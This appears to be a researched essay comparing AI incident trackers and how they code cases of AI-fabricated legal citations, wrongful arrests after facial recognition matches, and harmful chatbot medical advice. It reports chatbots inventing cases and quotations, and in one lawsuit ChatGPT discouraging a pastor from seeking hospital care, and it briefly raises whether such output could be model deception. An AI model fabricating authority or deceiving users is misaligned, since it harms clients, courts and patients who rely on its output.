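The OECD could fairly say that its monitor does a different job from a hand-edited database. On the monitor's front page, the OECD calls it an "automated media discourse monitor" and marks it as a beta version. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD conference talk by the monitor's developers, presents it as a way to follow global mainstream media every day. The pipeline analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day, too many for human editors to read all the coverage, let alone agree on whether each lawyer was careless or dishonest.

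The loss of detail hardly matters for some purposes. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. Whether one Chicago article counts as complementary information won't affect such a trend much, as long as the error rate stays about the same. Mengesha and colleagues likewise think a database that overcounts some incidents can still give a reasonable lower bound for most harms, because so many harms go unreported.

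But the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an article introducing the definitions, also makes the more ambitious promise that the monitor will help to identify "the underlying causes of failure". Speed is a weaker defence for that purpose, because someone looking for causes needs to know whether a legal tool failed or a lawyer skipped a check, and the rationales are worded too erratically to settle that. A separate process for submitting incidents, based on the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), might eventually supply better information.

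Every entry in the OECD monitor carries a notice that its information should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its members, and the summary and top rationale end with the words "AI generated". It would therefore be wrong to write that the OECD has found that State Farm's software malfunctioned. In the Chicago entry, however, the "AI generated" label appears on the rationale at the top but not on the identical paragraph under the *Tribune* article. The methodology page also attributes the views in the monitor solely to the news outlets that published them, which can't be right for rationales that a model wrote.

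Readers who see a notice that a machine wrote the text still don't know how often the machine is wrong. *RiskNet* (2026), another dataset of AI risks built from news, publishes error rates for its pipeline. In a test on 2,000 items, about 95.5 percent of the items the pipeline identified as risks were correct, and it found about 97 percent of the actual risks. The OECD's methodology page has no comparable figures. Such figures would help readers judge the incident label, but a high score on that task would not make the words "misuse" and "malfunction" more reliable.

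To check those words, a reader needs evidence for each one. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, has a stricter rule: its coder must support every label with a passage copied exactly from the source material, and a label is void if nobody can find the passage there. Where no passage supports a value, the coder enters "unknown" or "unclear". Under this rule, the model would have had to quote the sentence in the news report that supported its claim that State Farm's tool malfunctioned, and a reader could have seen whether the same report mentioned Robinson's mistake about the citation check.

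## Trackers built around court rulings and public controversies

Court rulings often contain evidence that news summaries lack. A judge who finds a false citation can order the person who filed it to explain where it came from, and then decide how much of the explanation to believe. Damien Charlotin builds his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, from such rulings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he began it in April 2025, when he noticed while teaching how little data there was on the problem, and that he had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. He finds them through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and tag the details.

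### What counts as a case

Charlotin's database includes a filing only if the court has at least implied that a party relied on hallucinated material and has discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, and Charlotin does not try to track fake citations in general. The AI Incident Database is more lenient, since its editors can admit a case on an allegation alone, as they did with the London housing claim.

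Some entries fit the rule only loosely. The one for the Manchester litigant is based on a report in the Law Society Gazette, and Charlotin notes that there may never have been a formal decision. Others involve no false citations or invented law. Charlotin records a Dutch tax case in which the appellant's side, hoping to reduce the registration tax on a Ferrari 812 Superfast, gave the court a ChatGPT list of ten supposedly comparable cars. The court rejected the comparison.

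Each row normally describes a court decision, so one row can cover several filings. The columns give the case, court, date, "party using AI", tool, nature of the hallucination, outcome and monetary penalty. Many rows also include a written summary. There is no column for the developer or for the people harmed.

The party column holds a category instead of a name. Most rows have "Lawyer" or "Pro Se Litigant" (someone representing themselves), but experts and paralegals also appear. Charlotin's row for a January 2026 case from the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh lists a judge as the party using AI, along with four fabricated cases.

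Like the AI Incident Database's deployer field, this column does not always identify who used the tool. In *Kruse v. Karlen*, the appellant told the court that he had hired an online consultant, supposedly an attorney, who used AI to prepare his filings, but the column lists "Pro Se Litigant". It lists the same category for Michael Cohen, although one of his lawyers filed the motion.

### Fabricated, misquoted and misrepresented authority

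Charlotin sorts false material into three main types and counts the examples of each. A fabricated case does not exist. A false quotation attributes words to a source that does not contain them. A misrepresented case is real but does not support the point the filer cites it for.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, illustrate all three of Charlotin's types with American filings. One litigant cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. Another cited *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision, for a sentence that is not in it. A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving defamation that the decision does not contain. They also distinguish two errors that Charlotin's types do not: attaching one case's name to another's reference, and citing the wrong page of the right case.

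The type of error gives some evidence about what the filer checked. Anyone who searches for a fabricated case should discover the problem at once. Finding a false quotation requires opening the decision and looking for the words, and catching a misrepresentation requires reading and understanding the decision. A lawyer who cites ten nonexistent cases has therefore probably checked nothing, but one who misdescribes a real case may have checked only that it exists.

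The type of error is less useful as evidence of AI use. Lawyers could misread or overstate real cases long before chatbots. Even a fabricated citation is not conclusive, since Liu and colleagues point to one that an American court discussed in 2009. The distinction between fabrication and other errors affects many filings. The company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors and found that 53 percent were fabricated citations, 26 percent misrepresented real cases and 20 percent were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*.

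Charlotin's row for *Mata v. Avianca* looks like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Court and date | Southern District of New York, June 22, 2023 |
| Party using AI | Lawyer |
| AI tool | ChatGPT |
| Nature of hallucination | Fabricated case law (10), false quotes from case law (1), misrepresented case law (7) |
| Outcome | Fine for the lawyers and their firm; letters to the client and judges |
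| Monetary penalty | 5,000 USD |

The written summary mentions "at least six" nonexistent decisions, while the table gives ten. The row gives no reason for the difference, but the higher count may include precedents cited inside the invented decisions.

The summary also covers the finding of bad faith and the lawyers' decision to stand by the cases after others had questioned them. The AI Incident Database's codes for the same event have no field for either. But Charlotin's table has no separate column for bad faith, so a researcher who sorts it by outcome will find a $5,000 fine and have to read the summary to learn why the judge imposed it.

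### What rulings record about the filer

Judges often establish whether a filer checked the citations and whether they admitted, concealed or repeated the error. The Australian case *In re Dayal* is among the clearest examples of user error in the database. A lawyer admitted that an AI module in his firm's practice software had generated a list of authorities and that he had not verified it. The judge found that nobody else at the firm had checked it either. The court accepted his apology and referred him to the regulator, which later barred him from running his own practice and put him under supervision for two years.

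A Wisconsin appeal, *N.E.W. Credit Union v. Mehlhorn*, is harder to classify. The credit union pointed out that its opponent, who had no lawyer, had cited nonexistent cases, and suggested that she had used AI. In her reply, she ignored the suggestion and cited eight new cases, four of which the court could not find either. The ruling shows that she repeated the conduct after a warning, but not whether she understood what had gone wrong.

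In the Israeli case *Nitzan v. Adar BaEmakim Properties*, Judge Daniel Kirs ordered a lawyer to produce the Supreme Court decisions he had quoted, and the quotations were not in them. The lawyer said he had read the cases and written the passages himself as summaries. If that is true, the false quotations did not come from AI, yet the tool column in Charlotin's database is marked "Implied". The entry's written summary, which a note credits to Google's Gemini 2.5, includes the lawyer's account, so readers can see the discrepancy.

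Some of the worst conduct comes after the first filing. A judge suspended the Colorado lawyer Zachariah Crabill, who had found the fake cases before the hearing, kept quiet and falsely blamed an intern, according to Vaquill's account of the disciplinary summary. The AI Incident Database codes his case as unintentional, with AI as the main cause. That coding may fit the original motion, but it doesn't fit the false claim about the intern, which must have been deliberate.

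In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, someone deleted the fake citations from a filing but left in the legal claims they had supported. The court called this a coverup. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Courts describe such conduct in enough detail that the newsletter Legalytics could base a review of 100 recently resolved cases on it. The size of a penalty is a poor measure of how careless the first filing was, because the court may be punishing what the lawyer did afterward.

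### The Spanish Constitutional Court

Like the judge in the London housing case, Spain's Constitutional Court reached firm conclusions about a lawyer without knowing whether AI was involved. In September 2024 it considered a complaint in which the lawyer had quoted from 19 supposed decisions of the court, none of which existed. The lawyer blamed a database error but offered no evidence of one.

According to Charlotin's summary, the court thought the citations could have come from AI, disorganised use of a database, or invention, and did not decide which. It held that their origin was irrelevant because lawyers have a duty to verify whatever they submit. The judges unanimously found that the lawyer had breached the respect owed to the court. They issued a formal warning instead of a fine because the lawyer had no earlier offences, and referred the matter to the Barcelona Bar.

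The court's reasoning makes sense for professional discipline, but it leaves open which of three quite different events an incident database should record. The lawyer may have passed on a false AI output, mixed up some records without using AI, or forged the 19 decisions. Charlotin's row lists the lawyer as the "party using AI", the tool as "Unidentified" and the 19 decisions under "Nature of Hallucination". Under these headings, the case is recorded as the first kind of event, although the court declined to decide which of the three occurred.

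Most courts have little reason to investigate the model, because the person who signed a filing answers for its contents and the company that made the chatbot is usually not a party to the case. A judge can decide whether to punish the filer without knowing the prompts or the model's version, or testing how the model behaves. In another Dutch tax dispute, over the value of a property, the court did object that a representative had not disclosed the questions he had asked ChatGPT. But the court wanted the questions so it could decide how much weight the answers deserved, and did not need to know why ChatGPT had produced them.

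Vaquill downloaded the database on October 12, 2026, and found 587 American entries involving lawyers. Only 117 of them, or 20 percent, had a named tool in the tool column. The tool was listed as "Implied" in 321 and "Unidentified" in 145. "Unidentified" does not reliably mean that someone used an unknown AI tool. Charlotin also applies it to a Texas appeal in which the judges wrote that they could not tell whether the appellant had used AI at all.

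A tracker entry that names a tool is weak evidence about the model. The name often comes from the filer, who may find it less embarrassing to blame a chatbot than to admit to inventing a case. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer named two legal research services among her sources, and the court did not determine which had produced the errors. Even when everyone agrees that ChatGPT invented a case, that alone does not show whether the invention was an ordinary error or model deception.

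### Studies of who files false citations

Rulings are much better evidence about the filers. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases from Charlotin's database in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that the court or the opposing side linked to AI. The rulings dated from June 2023 to October 2025. She read the orders, consulted court records when needed and looked up the size of each firm.

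Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40 percent were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56 percent of cases, the defendant in 31 percent, and neither in the rest. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one who appeared in four within 30 days. The records included a tool's name in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved some version of ChatGPT.

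These results describe only the lawyers whom courts caught. They do not show that lawyers in small firms are more careless, because Pfefferkorn did not compare the lawyers who were caught with all those who used AI, or even with all those who filed documents. Lawyers in large firms may check their work better, or their colleagues may catch errors before a judge does. The tool counts also do not show that ChatGPT is less reliable than its competitors, since it may have more users.

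Pfefferkorn left out 160 cases involving people without lawyers, who already made up the majority of American cases. Their share had hardly changed a year later, when Vaquill counted 885 such entries out of 1,492, or 59 percent. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders since updated with figures from April 2026, gives worldwide figures of 803 people without lawyers, 509 attorneys and 16 judges among 1,345 entries. A tracker dominated by people without legal training needs a different definition of user error from one about lawyers, because someone who cannot afford a legal database may be unable to do the checking that a task requires.

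For Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), Jukka Ruohonen searched 719 entries for words describing the outcome. He found warnings in about 28 percent, fines in about 19 percent, no sanction in 2 percent and dismissal of the case in another 2 percent. About half the entries matched none of these four groups, probably as much because the wording of the outcome column varies as because of what the courts decided. Most of the 51 American fines he plotted were below 5,000 dollars.

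The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, but a test by Liu and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. They gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of false citations fell from about 25 percent in the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 percent in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 percent in GPT-5.1. They tested no models released after late 2025, so their results don't rule out later improvement.

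The recent totals are also incomplete. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, and at most 117 of those are from the fourth quarter. At least 33 were added late to earlier periods, so the third-quarter total may still rise.

### AIAAIC's controversies

The AIAAIC repository covers a much wider range of events, whether or not a court has considered them. Contributors record when an event occurred, the sector affected, the issues it raised (such as privacy or ethics) and its impact. Because many people contribute, the terms vary from entry to entry.

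*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a University of Waterloo study, used these records to build a more consistent scheme. The researchers downloaded 622 reports of events from 2023 and 2024 and selected those labeled as privacy or ethical issues. After weekly updates and screening, they had 202 incidents. Two researchers coded the same reports independently and met weekly to settle disagreements and revise the codes. The method section does not give their rate of agreement before these discussions, so readers cannot tell how difficult it was to reach a consensus.

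An incident could have several causes, which is why the shares add up to more than 100 percent:

| Group of causes | Incidents | Examples of codes |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 117 (58%) | No informed consent; breach of legal standards |
| Human | 69 (34%) | Abuse of AI tools; over-trusting AI |
| AI technical | 25 (12%) | Hallucination or malfunction; bias |
| AI developer | 10 (5%) | Problematic functions built into the system |
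| Governmental | 8 (4%) | Legal loopholes; attempts to sway public opinion |

For 15 incidents, the reports gave no cause.

Two of the human codes separate deliberate abuse from misplaced trust. "Abuse of AI tools" means intentional use for unethical, illegal or harmful ends, while "over-trusting AI" means relying on a system's output without adequately verifying it. Other trackers that use the word "misuse" do not clearly separate the two. In one example of over-trusting, which is similar to a false citation, a child protection worker used AI to draft a report for a custody case, did not review it properly and left errors in it.

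A coder could record *Mata* under both over-trusting and hallucination without choosing a main cause. The April 2023 affidavit would be harder to code, because by then Schwartz had strong reason to doubt the cases. Over-trusting no longer describes his conduct well, but "abuse" would suggest that he exploited ChatGPT on purpose. The hallucination code also covers misinterpretation, malfunction and inefficiency, and the scheme has no code for a model that deceives.

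The study's separate list of responsible entities would be harder to apply. It includes developers, AI algorithms, malicious people, users who misinterpret a system's output, and organisations or public authorities that adopt AI. Its example of user misinterpretation is a person who believed AI-generated content labelled as satire. Schwartz would fit that category if believing a false answer counts as misinterpreting it. Otherwise, his law firm might count as an adopting organisation, even though he started using ChatGPT on his own initiative.

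The percentages should not be applied to false citations. Organisational causes are the most common in the table largely because the sample consists of privacy and ethics cases, in which companies often used people's data without permission. An invented citation is mainly an accuracy problem, so the study would have left it out unless a contributor had also given it one of the two labels used to select cases. The researchers checked 20 reports without those labels and found that 12 met their definitions. If that proportion held for the other 400 or so, they missed about 250 relevant incidents, more than they analysed. They argue that the extra cases showed the same themes, which would support the list of categories but not the share of incidents in each.

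### Why the counts differ

*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), has a looser inclusion rule than Charlotin's. It includes confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, along with related false citations. Lee warns that inclusion does not establish that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly, and that his total counts research entries, which may not all be separate judgments. People without lawyers account for 64 percent of the entries in his provisional classification.

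| Tracker | Unit | What gets a case in | False-citation cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | Court decision | The court finds or implies reliance on hallucinated material | 2,334 by November 23, 2026, including some without false citations |
| Lee | Research entry, UK only | A confirmed, suspected or disputed AI error, or a related false citation | 100 by October 28, 2026 |
| AI Incident Database | Event | Alleged harm or near harm with an AI system implicated | At least 19; no full count known |
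| OECD monitor | Cluster of news articles | An event that led to harm, or plausibly could | No count known |
| AIAAIC | Incident or controversy | Public concern can be enough | No count known |

Charlotin's list on this one subject is longer than the AI Incident Database's whole catalogue, which had about 1,600 incidents when MIT described it. The definitions do not explain the gap, because a court order could serve as the one public source that the AI Incident Database needs. Its editors could admit most of Charlotin's cases if someone submitted them and the editors had time to write them up. They could also group many of the ChatGPT cases as variants of *Mata*, which would reduce the number of separate incidents.

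News coverage probably accounts for much of the rest. Lawyers who sue Walmart, or who represent Anthropic or MyPillow's chief executive, attract reporters. In *Martin v. Taylor County*, a Texas judge mentioned the nonexistent law in a footnote while dismissing a suit brought by someone without a lawyer. Charlotin searches court decisions directly, so he can find a footnote like that, but a database that depends on news reports is likely to miss it. Of the ten AI Incident Database entries whose cause codes were compared earlier, only the Manchester case involved a litigant without a lawyer.

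The OECD's total of about 19,500 entries covers every kind of AI incident and hazard. Because the OECD builds entries by grouping news articles, one filing can produce several entries or share an entry with another case. But the OECD can include false citations that no judge has ruled on yet, as well as those in government reports that no judge will see. Charlotin's database leaves out both, along with false citations that nobody in court noticed. There is no reliable estimate of how many went unnoticed.

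## What harm is recorded, and to whom

In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a defence lawyer, Stephen Aarons, and held him in contempt for failing to check a brief he had prepared with ChatGPT. The brief, for a client appealing against a murder conviction, contained fictitious police testimony and witnesses generated by ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026).

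A tracker could record three things in this case as harm. The first is the false content, which put testimony that nobody had given into the court's file. The second is the damage to other people, above all the client, whose appeal relied on that brief. The court said that Aarons had shown "a lack of concern for his client". The third is the penalty Aarons received.

The size of a penalty is a poor measure of the damage. Oscar Brownfield, who represented himself in a federal case in Oklahoma, filed an AI-assisted motion that cited fictitious cases. The other side asked for $7,000 for the time spent on the motion, and the judge fined him $500, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). The $7,000 is the opponent's figure and may be too high, but a coder who recorded only the fine would miss most of the claimed loss.

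In a hospital's bankruptcy case in Alabama, the judge reprimanded a creditor's lawyer, Cassie Preston, for filings with fake citations. He wrote that she had diverted "time, money, and attention from the debtors' efforts at rehabilitation" (Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025)). A reprimand carries no fine, so anyone who measured the financial harm by the penalty would record it as zero.

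Sometimes the penalty for relying on false AI output is also the harm. Oregon's Supreme Court dismissed a petition because of false AI-generated citations (Buckley, 2026, *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*). A dismissal like this punishes a bad filing, but the petitioner loses the case whether or not they wrote it.

### Harmed parties and "judicial integrity"

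The AI Incident Database's party fields record who was harmed, but not how. Its page on judicial integrity lists "Legal system" and "Judicial integrity" as harmed parties in the Walmart hoverboard case, along with the fined lawyers and their clients. The list doesn't separate those who were penalized from those who were damaged, so only a reader who already knows the case can tell them apart.

Editors can list a misled court by name in this field. For a Norwegian case, they listed the lawyer's unnamed clients and the country's supreme court, which they entered twice, as "Supreme Court of Norway" and as "Høyesterett", its Norwegian name. For *Lacey v. State Farm*, they listed the opposing lawyers and Michael Wilner, the retired judge who sanctioned the two firms.

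The AI Incident Database also lists courts as harmed parties when they only lost time. The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years over submissions that cited nonexistent cases, and said that checking the errors had taken substantial time and impaired its work. Courts in Berlin and Cologne reportedly had to check suspect citations too. The database lists all three courts as harmed, although none of its titles or descriptions suggests that the false citations misled them. Counting the courts in the harmed-party field therefore won't show how often false citations have misled judges.

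The *Mata* entry does not list the court as a harmed party, although Judge Castel's list of harms included the court's lost time and damage to judges' reputations.

"Judicial integrity" and a similar label, "Epistemic integrity", are abstractions, but there is a reasonable argument for including them. Castel thought fake opinions make the public more cynical about courts, and a list of named people would leave that harm out. Each label also has a page that collects related incidents, which makes them easier to find.

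But the labels cover very different events. The incidents under "Judicial integrity" include the error-filled brief in *Coomer v. Lindell*, the jailing of a Tennessee woman after a false face match, and an AI-generated video that Philippine politicians shared in support of their vice president during her impeachment. All three also come under "Epistemic integrity", presumably something like the public's ability to know what is true. The AI Incident Database's *AI-enabled decision support systems* page lists New York City's release of disputed performance ratings for thousands of teachers under that label too.

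It is also unclear when judicial integrity counts as harmed. In *Coomer* the judge noticed the errors and fined the lawyers, so the court's safeguards arguably worked. If an attempt to rely on false law is enough, the label applies to every false citation filed in court and adds no information beyond the fact of the filing.

### The OECD's harm types

The OECD monitor records kinds of harm and broad classes of "affected stakeholders" instead of names. The table shows its codes for four citation cases. In the Utah case, Richard Bednar filed a brief that a law clerk had prepared with ChatGPT (OECD, *Utah Lawyer Sanctioned for AI-Generated False Legal Citations*, 2025).

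| Entry | Reputational | Public interest | Economic or property | Psychological | Human or fundamental rights | Affected stakeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Workers, government, general public |
| California and New Jersey | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Consumers, general public |
| Chicago Housing Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Government, workers |
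| State Farm | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Other |

The "public interest" type probably covers both misleading a court and wasting its time. The rationale for the OECD entry on California and New Jersey mentions both. Because all four entries have this type, it can't be used to distinguish a judge who believed a fake case from one who only spent time looking for it.

The facts don't explain very well why the Chicago case was coded as psychological harm. The OECD entry's summary mentions "professional embarrassment", but none of the seven rationales mentions distress. Bednar's embarrassment was presumably at least as great, because a court had already sanctioned him and newspapers in several countries covered it. Perhaps the articles on Chicago described someone's distress and the summary left it out. Otherwise, the model seems to have coded embarrassment as psychological harm in the Chicago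 case but not in Bednar's.

The rights code is just as hard to justify, because the OECD entry on State Farm has it and the Chicago entry doesn't. According to the State Farm summary, the filings undermined the plaintiffs' rights, which is a fair reason to choose the code. But the Chicago lawyers cited a fake case while trying to overturn a jury verdict, so their opponents' rights were at stake too. Three of the model's seven rationales for Chicago even describe the filing as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

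State Farm is the only one of the four entries not coded as economic harm. The opposing lawyers found the errors, and lawyers' time usually costs someone money. The entry's summary includes no penalty, since the lawyers had only apologised, while the other three entries include fines, financial penalties or possible sanctions. The economic code may cover what the careless lawyer had to pay, or might have to, but not what the other side spent.

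Four entries are too few to establish this, and the Chicago code could refer to the $24 million verdict instead. If this reading is right, a researcher who added up "economic" incidents to estimate victims' losses from false citations would count some punishments as losses.

The stakeholder classes don't resolve the ambiguity, because none of the values in these entries refers specifically to a client, an opponent or a court. "Government" could mean the court in the Utah entry. In the Chicago entry, it could mean the court or the housing authority, a public body that was also the client. "Workers" presumably means the lawyers.

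The monitor does not show how serious each harm was. The Utah and Chicago entries have a "Severity" field, but its value in both is "AI incident".

### Severity ratings in the MIT tracker

MIT's tracker includes a rating of how bad each harm was. Simon Mylius added the ratings because the MIT domain taxonomy sorts types of risk and has no specific categories for some harms that policymakers care about, such as death or financial loss. He adapted ten categories from CSET's harm taxonomy, as he explained on the AI Incident Database's blog. They are physical harm, financial loss, invasion of privacy, property damage, infrastructure damage, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, violations of human or civil rights, and harm to democratic norms.

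None of these ten categories covers damage to reputation, distress or wasted court time, though the scale has since grown to 13. The false content itself has no obvious category either, because an invented legal case is not toxic and usually not malicious.

The next table shows where the harms of a false citation would probably go in each tracker. These placements are based on the category names and the entries discussed above, and a coder could reasonably disagree with several of them.

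| Harm | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT severity scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge believes a fake case | The court, the judge or "Judicial integrity" | Public interest, perhaps rights | Democratic norms or civil rights, at a stretch |
| A court loses time | The same | Public interest | Financial loss, if someone puts a price on the time |
| The opponent pays lawyers to look for the case | The opponent | Economic or property | Financial loss |
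| The client loses an argument or a case | The client | Rights, or economic | Civil rights or financial loss |
| The lawyer pays a fine | The lawyer | Economic or property | Financial loss |
| The lawyer is embarrassed | The lawyer | Reputational, perhaps psychological | None |

On the MIT scale, the lawyer's fine and the opponent's costs both count as financial loss. The severity rating is likely to be more dependable for financial loss than for the harm of misleading a court. Mylius found that the tool disagreed with human raters more often in qualitative categories, which depend on how the reports describe the harm, than in quantitative ones. Every report will give the same figure for a $5,000 fine, but raters have to judge the effect on democratic norms.

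Mylius does not claim that a given level means the same thing in different categories, so readers have no basis for adding up a case's ratings or concluding that a high score for financial loss outweighs a medium one for civil rights.

### Jailed after a false match

In the citation cases, much of the recorded harm falls on the lawyers who relied on the output. By contrast, Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, had no part in the decision that harmed her. She spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud case in North Dakota, where she says she had never been.

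Police in West Fargo had used Clearview AI, which searches billions of photos from the internet, to look for the person on a fake ID. It reportedly returned Lipps as a potential suspect. West Fargo police did not have enough evidence to file charges but shared the report with police in neighbouring Fargo, according to IBTimes UK's *Grandma Jailed for 5 Months After Facial Recognition Error*.

Accounts differ on how Fargo's police used the facial recognition match. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that the officer in charge appears to have relied solely on the match and on basic comparisons with sources such as Lipps's social media accounts. SlashGear's *Police AI Led To The Arrest Of A Woman* reports that Fargo's police chief said the case was not "solely based" on the AI lead. Both could be true, since looking at someone's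 social media is a further check, though a weak one. Lipps's lawyer eventually used bank records to show that she was innocent, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Lipps has sued for $10 million.

The codes in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1416* (2026) give AI as the main cause, "unintentional" as the intent and lack of capability or robustness as the risk. The editor listed six harmed parties:

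- Angela Lipps
- people misidentified by facial recognition systems
- biometric data subjects
- privacy
- judicial integrity
- epistemic integrity

This list includes everyone and everything plausibly harmed, but Lipps's months in jail carry no more weight in the field than the harm to epistemic integrity. Readers have to go to the description to learn what happened to her, including the jail term and her separation from her home and family. The entry also contains a stray report about more than 1,000 layoffs at a company in Kenya. If the MIT pipeline processed that report along with the others, it could have recorded a harm unrelated to Lipps.

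The OECD covers her case together with that of a Baltimore student whom an AI surveillance camera wrongly flagged as carrying a gun. The OECD's *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing* (2026) blames "overreliance on AI outputs" in its summary and refers to "malfunction or erroneous outputs" in its rationale.

In a similar case, Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma, also spent six months in jail after a false match, this time over bank fraud in Maryland. The OECD's separate entry for her case, *Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Woman, Leading to Wrongful Six-Month Incarceration* (2026), lists harm to rights, psychological harm and reputational harm. All three fit the facts. But the Chicago entry also lists psychological and reputational harm, so a search for either type will return both her time in jail and the embarrassment of some lawyers in court.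 Of the three types, only harm to rights is missing from the Chicago entry, and the State Farm entry lists it too.

The types also omit any economic harm to Williams, though most people would lose their income if they spent six months in jail. The stakeholder field describes her as "General public", an odd label for the only person the police arrested.

The OECD's model can fail to record a harm even when people have been wrongfully arrested. The summary of the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) mentions three wrongful arrests, but the rationale refers to potential privacy harms and "no direct or indirect harm". The most likely reason is that the news article was mainly about the city's later policy changes, and the model classified the article instead of the earlier arrests.

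The AI Incident Database codes the police as inconsistently as it codes lawyers. In the case of Trevis Williams, whom New York police reportedly detained after another false match, it lists the city's police department as a deployer and "Law enforcement" as a harmed party. In Lipps's case, it lists "Law enforcement" as a deployer and no police among the harmed parties. An officer who relies on a false match may well suffer for it later, but listing the police and the man they detained as harmed parties in the same field doesn't show how different their positions were.

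### Court orders that cite invented cases

Lawrence Wheeler, an associate district judge in Stephens County, Oklahoma, reportedly used ChatGPT for legal research in a family case, and his order cited at least two decisions that do not exist. In the order, he denied one side's request for a psychological evaluation and reprimanded the attorney who had made it. Wheeler vacated the order after the attorney challenged it before the Oklahoma Supreme Court.

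Incident 1724 in the AI Incident Database lists Wheeler, his court and "Judges" as deployers. The harmed parties include Michael Beason, Adriane Capers and "Parties to legal proceedings". The party fields work well in that they can show a court as the source of the harm instead of its victim.

The database codes can't show what the harm was in one family-law case. The court ruled against one side based on legal authorities that were partly invented, and someone had to appeal to overturn the ruling. The order also reprimanded the attorney, who, as far as the entry shows, hadn't used the chatbot. In most citation cases the user is penalized, so a coder who assumed that the reprimanded person is always the careless one would code this case incorrectly.

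A Georgia murder case is more serious. Assistant district attorney Deborah Leslie opposed a new trial for Hannah Payne with a brief that cited nonexistent cases, and the trial court used the brief to deny Payne's request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026).

On appeal, Georgia's chief justice counted at least five citations to nonexistent cases in the trial court's order. At least five more citations did not support the point in question, and three quotations were not real. Leslie, the prosecutor, replied that someone had revised the order she had proposed, but the chief justice pointed out that the nonexistent cases had also been in her initial brief (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026)). The Georgia Supreme Court vacated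 the order, sent the case back and suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months.

This is a much clearer example of a misled court than a brief whose errors the other side catches. The person harmed was Payne, who lost her request in an order that cited nonexistent law. How badly she was harmed depends on whether she would have lost under real law, which the trial court still has to decide. Coders can't record that uncertainty with the OECD's harm types or a list of harmed parties. They could account for it in a severity rating, but only if they considered what would have happened without the false citations.

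Two federal judges also issued rulings with invented material in 2025, after members of their staff reportedly used AI. An intern's use of ChatGPT led to false citations in Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a New Jersey securities case. In Mississippi, a law clerk used Perplexity, another AI tool, to draft a restraining order for Judge Henry Wingate, and the order included fictitious plaintiffs. Wingate replaced it two days later, according to the AI Incident Database (2025). Unlike a lawyer's brief, a court order binds people as soon as a judge issues it, so false content can do damage even if the court corrects it quickly.

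### Medical advice, police reports and consultancy

The fields fit bodily harm best. Scott Winters, a pastor in Florida, consulted ChatGPT-4o about worsening dizziness and pain. According to his lawsuit, the chatbot attributed his symptoms to less serious causes, recommended staying still at home and discouraged him from going to hospital. He was reportedly hospitalized on July 13, 2025, with massive blood clots in both lungs. He alleges that the delay and inactivity contributed to his condition and to lasting harm (the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page).

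The OECD's definition and MIT's severity scale both have a category for injury, so Winters's illness would fit either one. Winters relied on the output and was also the person hurt, so a coder would not have to separate a user's penalty from a victim's loss. Deciding how much of the harm to attribute to the advice is harder. If the clots would have put him in hospital either way, the false output caused only the harm that earlier treatment would have prevented, but a severity code for a life-threatening illness would describe his whole condition.

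A false AI output in a police report can affect someone who never sees it. In incident 1299 in the AI Incident Database, body camera footage reportedly contradicted an immigration agent's account of using force, which ChatGPT had purportedly written. The listed harmed parties include "General public". The person the agent used force on has the most to lose from a false account, because officials might rely on it when deciding whether the force was justified.

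In incident 1829, an Arizona court released a drink-driving suspect after an AI-assisted police report raised questions about whether the police had had probable cause. The entry lists "legal system" among the harmed parties. The harm was the arrest if the suspect was innocent, and arguably the release if the suspect was guilty. The label covers both cases, so coders don't have to choose between them, but researchers can learn almost nothing from it about who was harmed.

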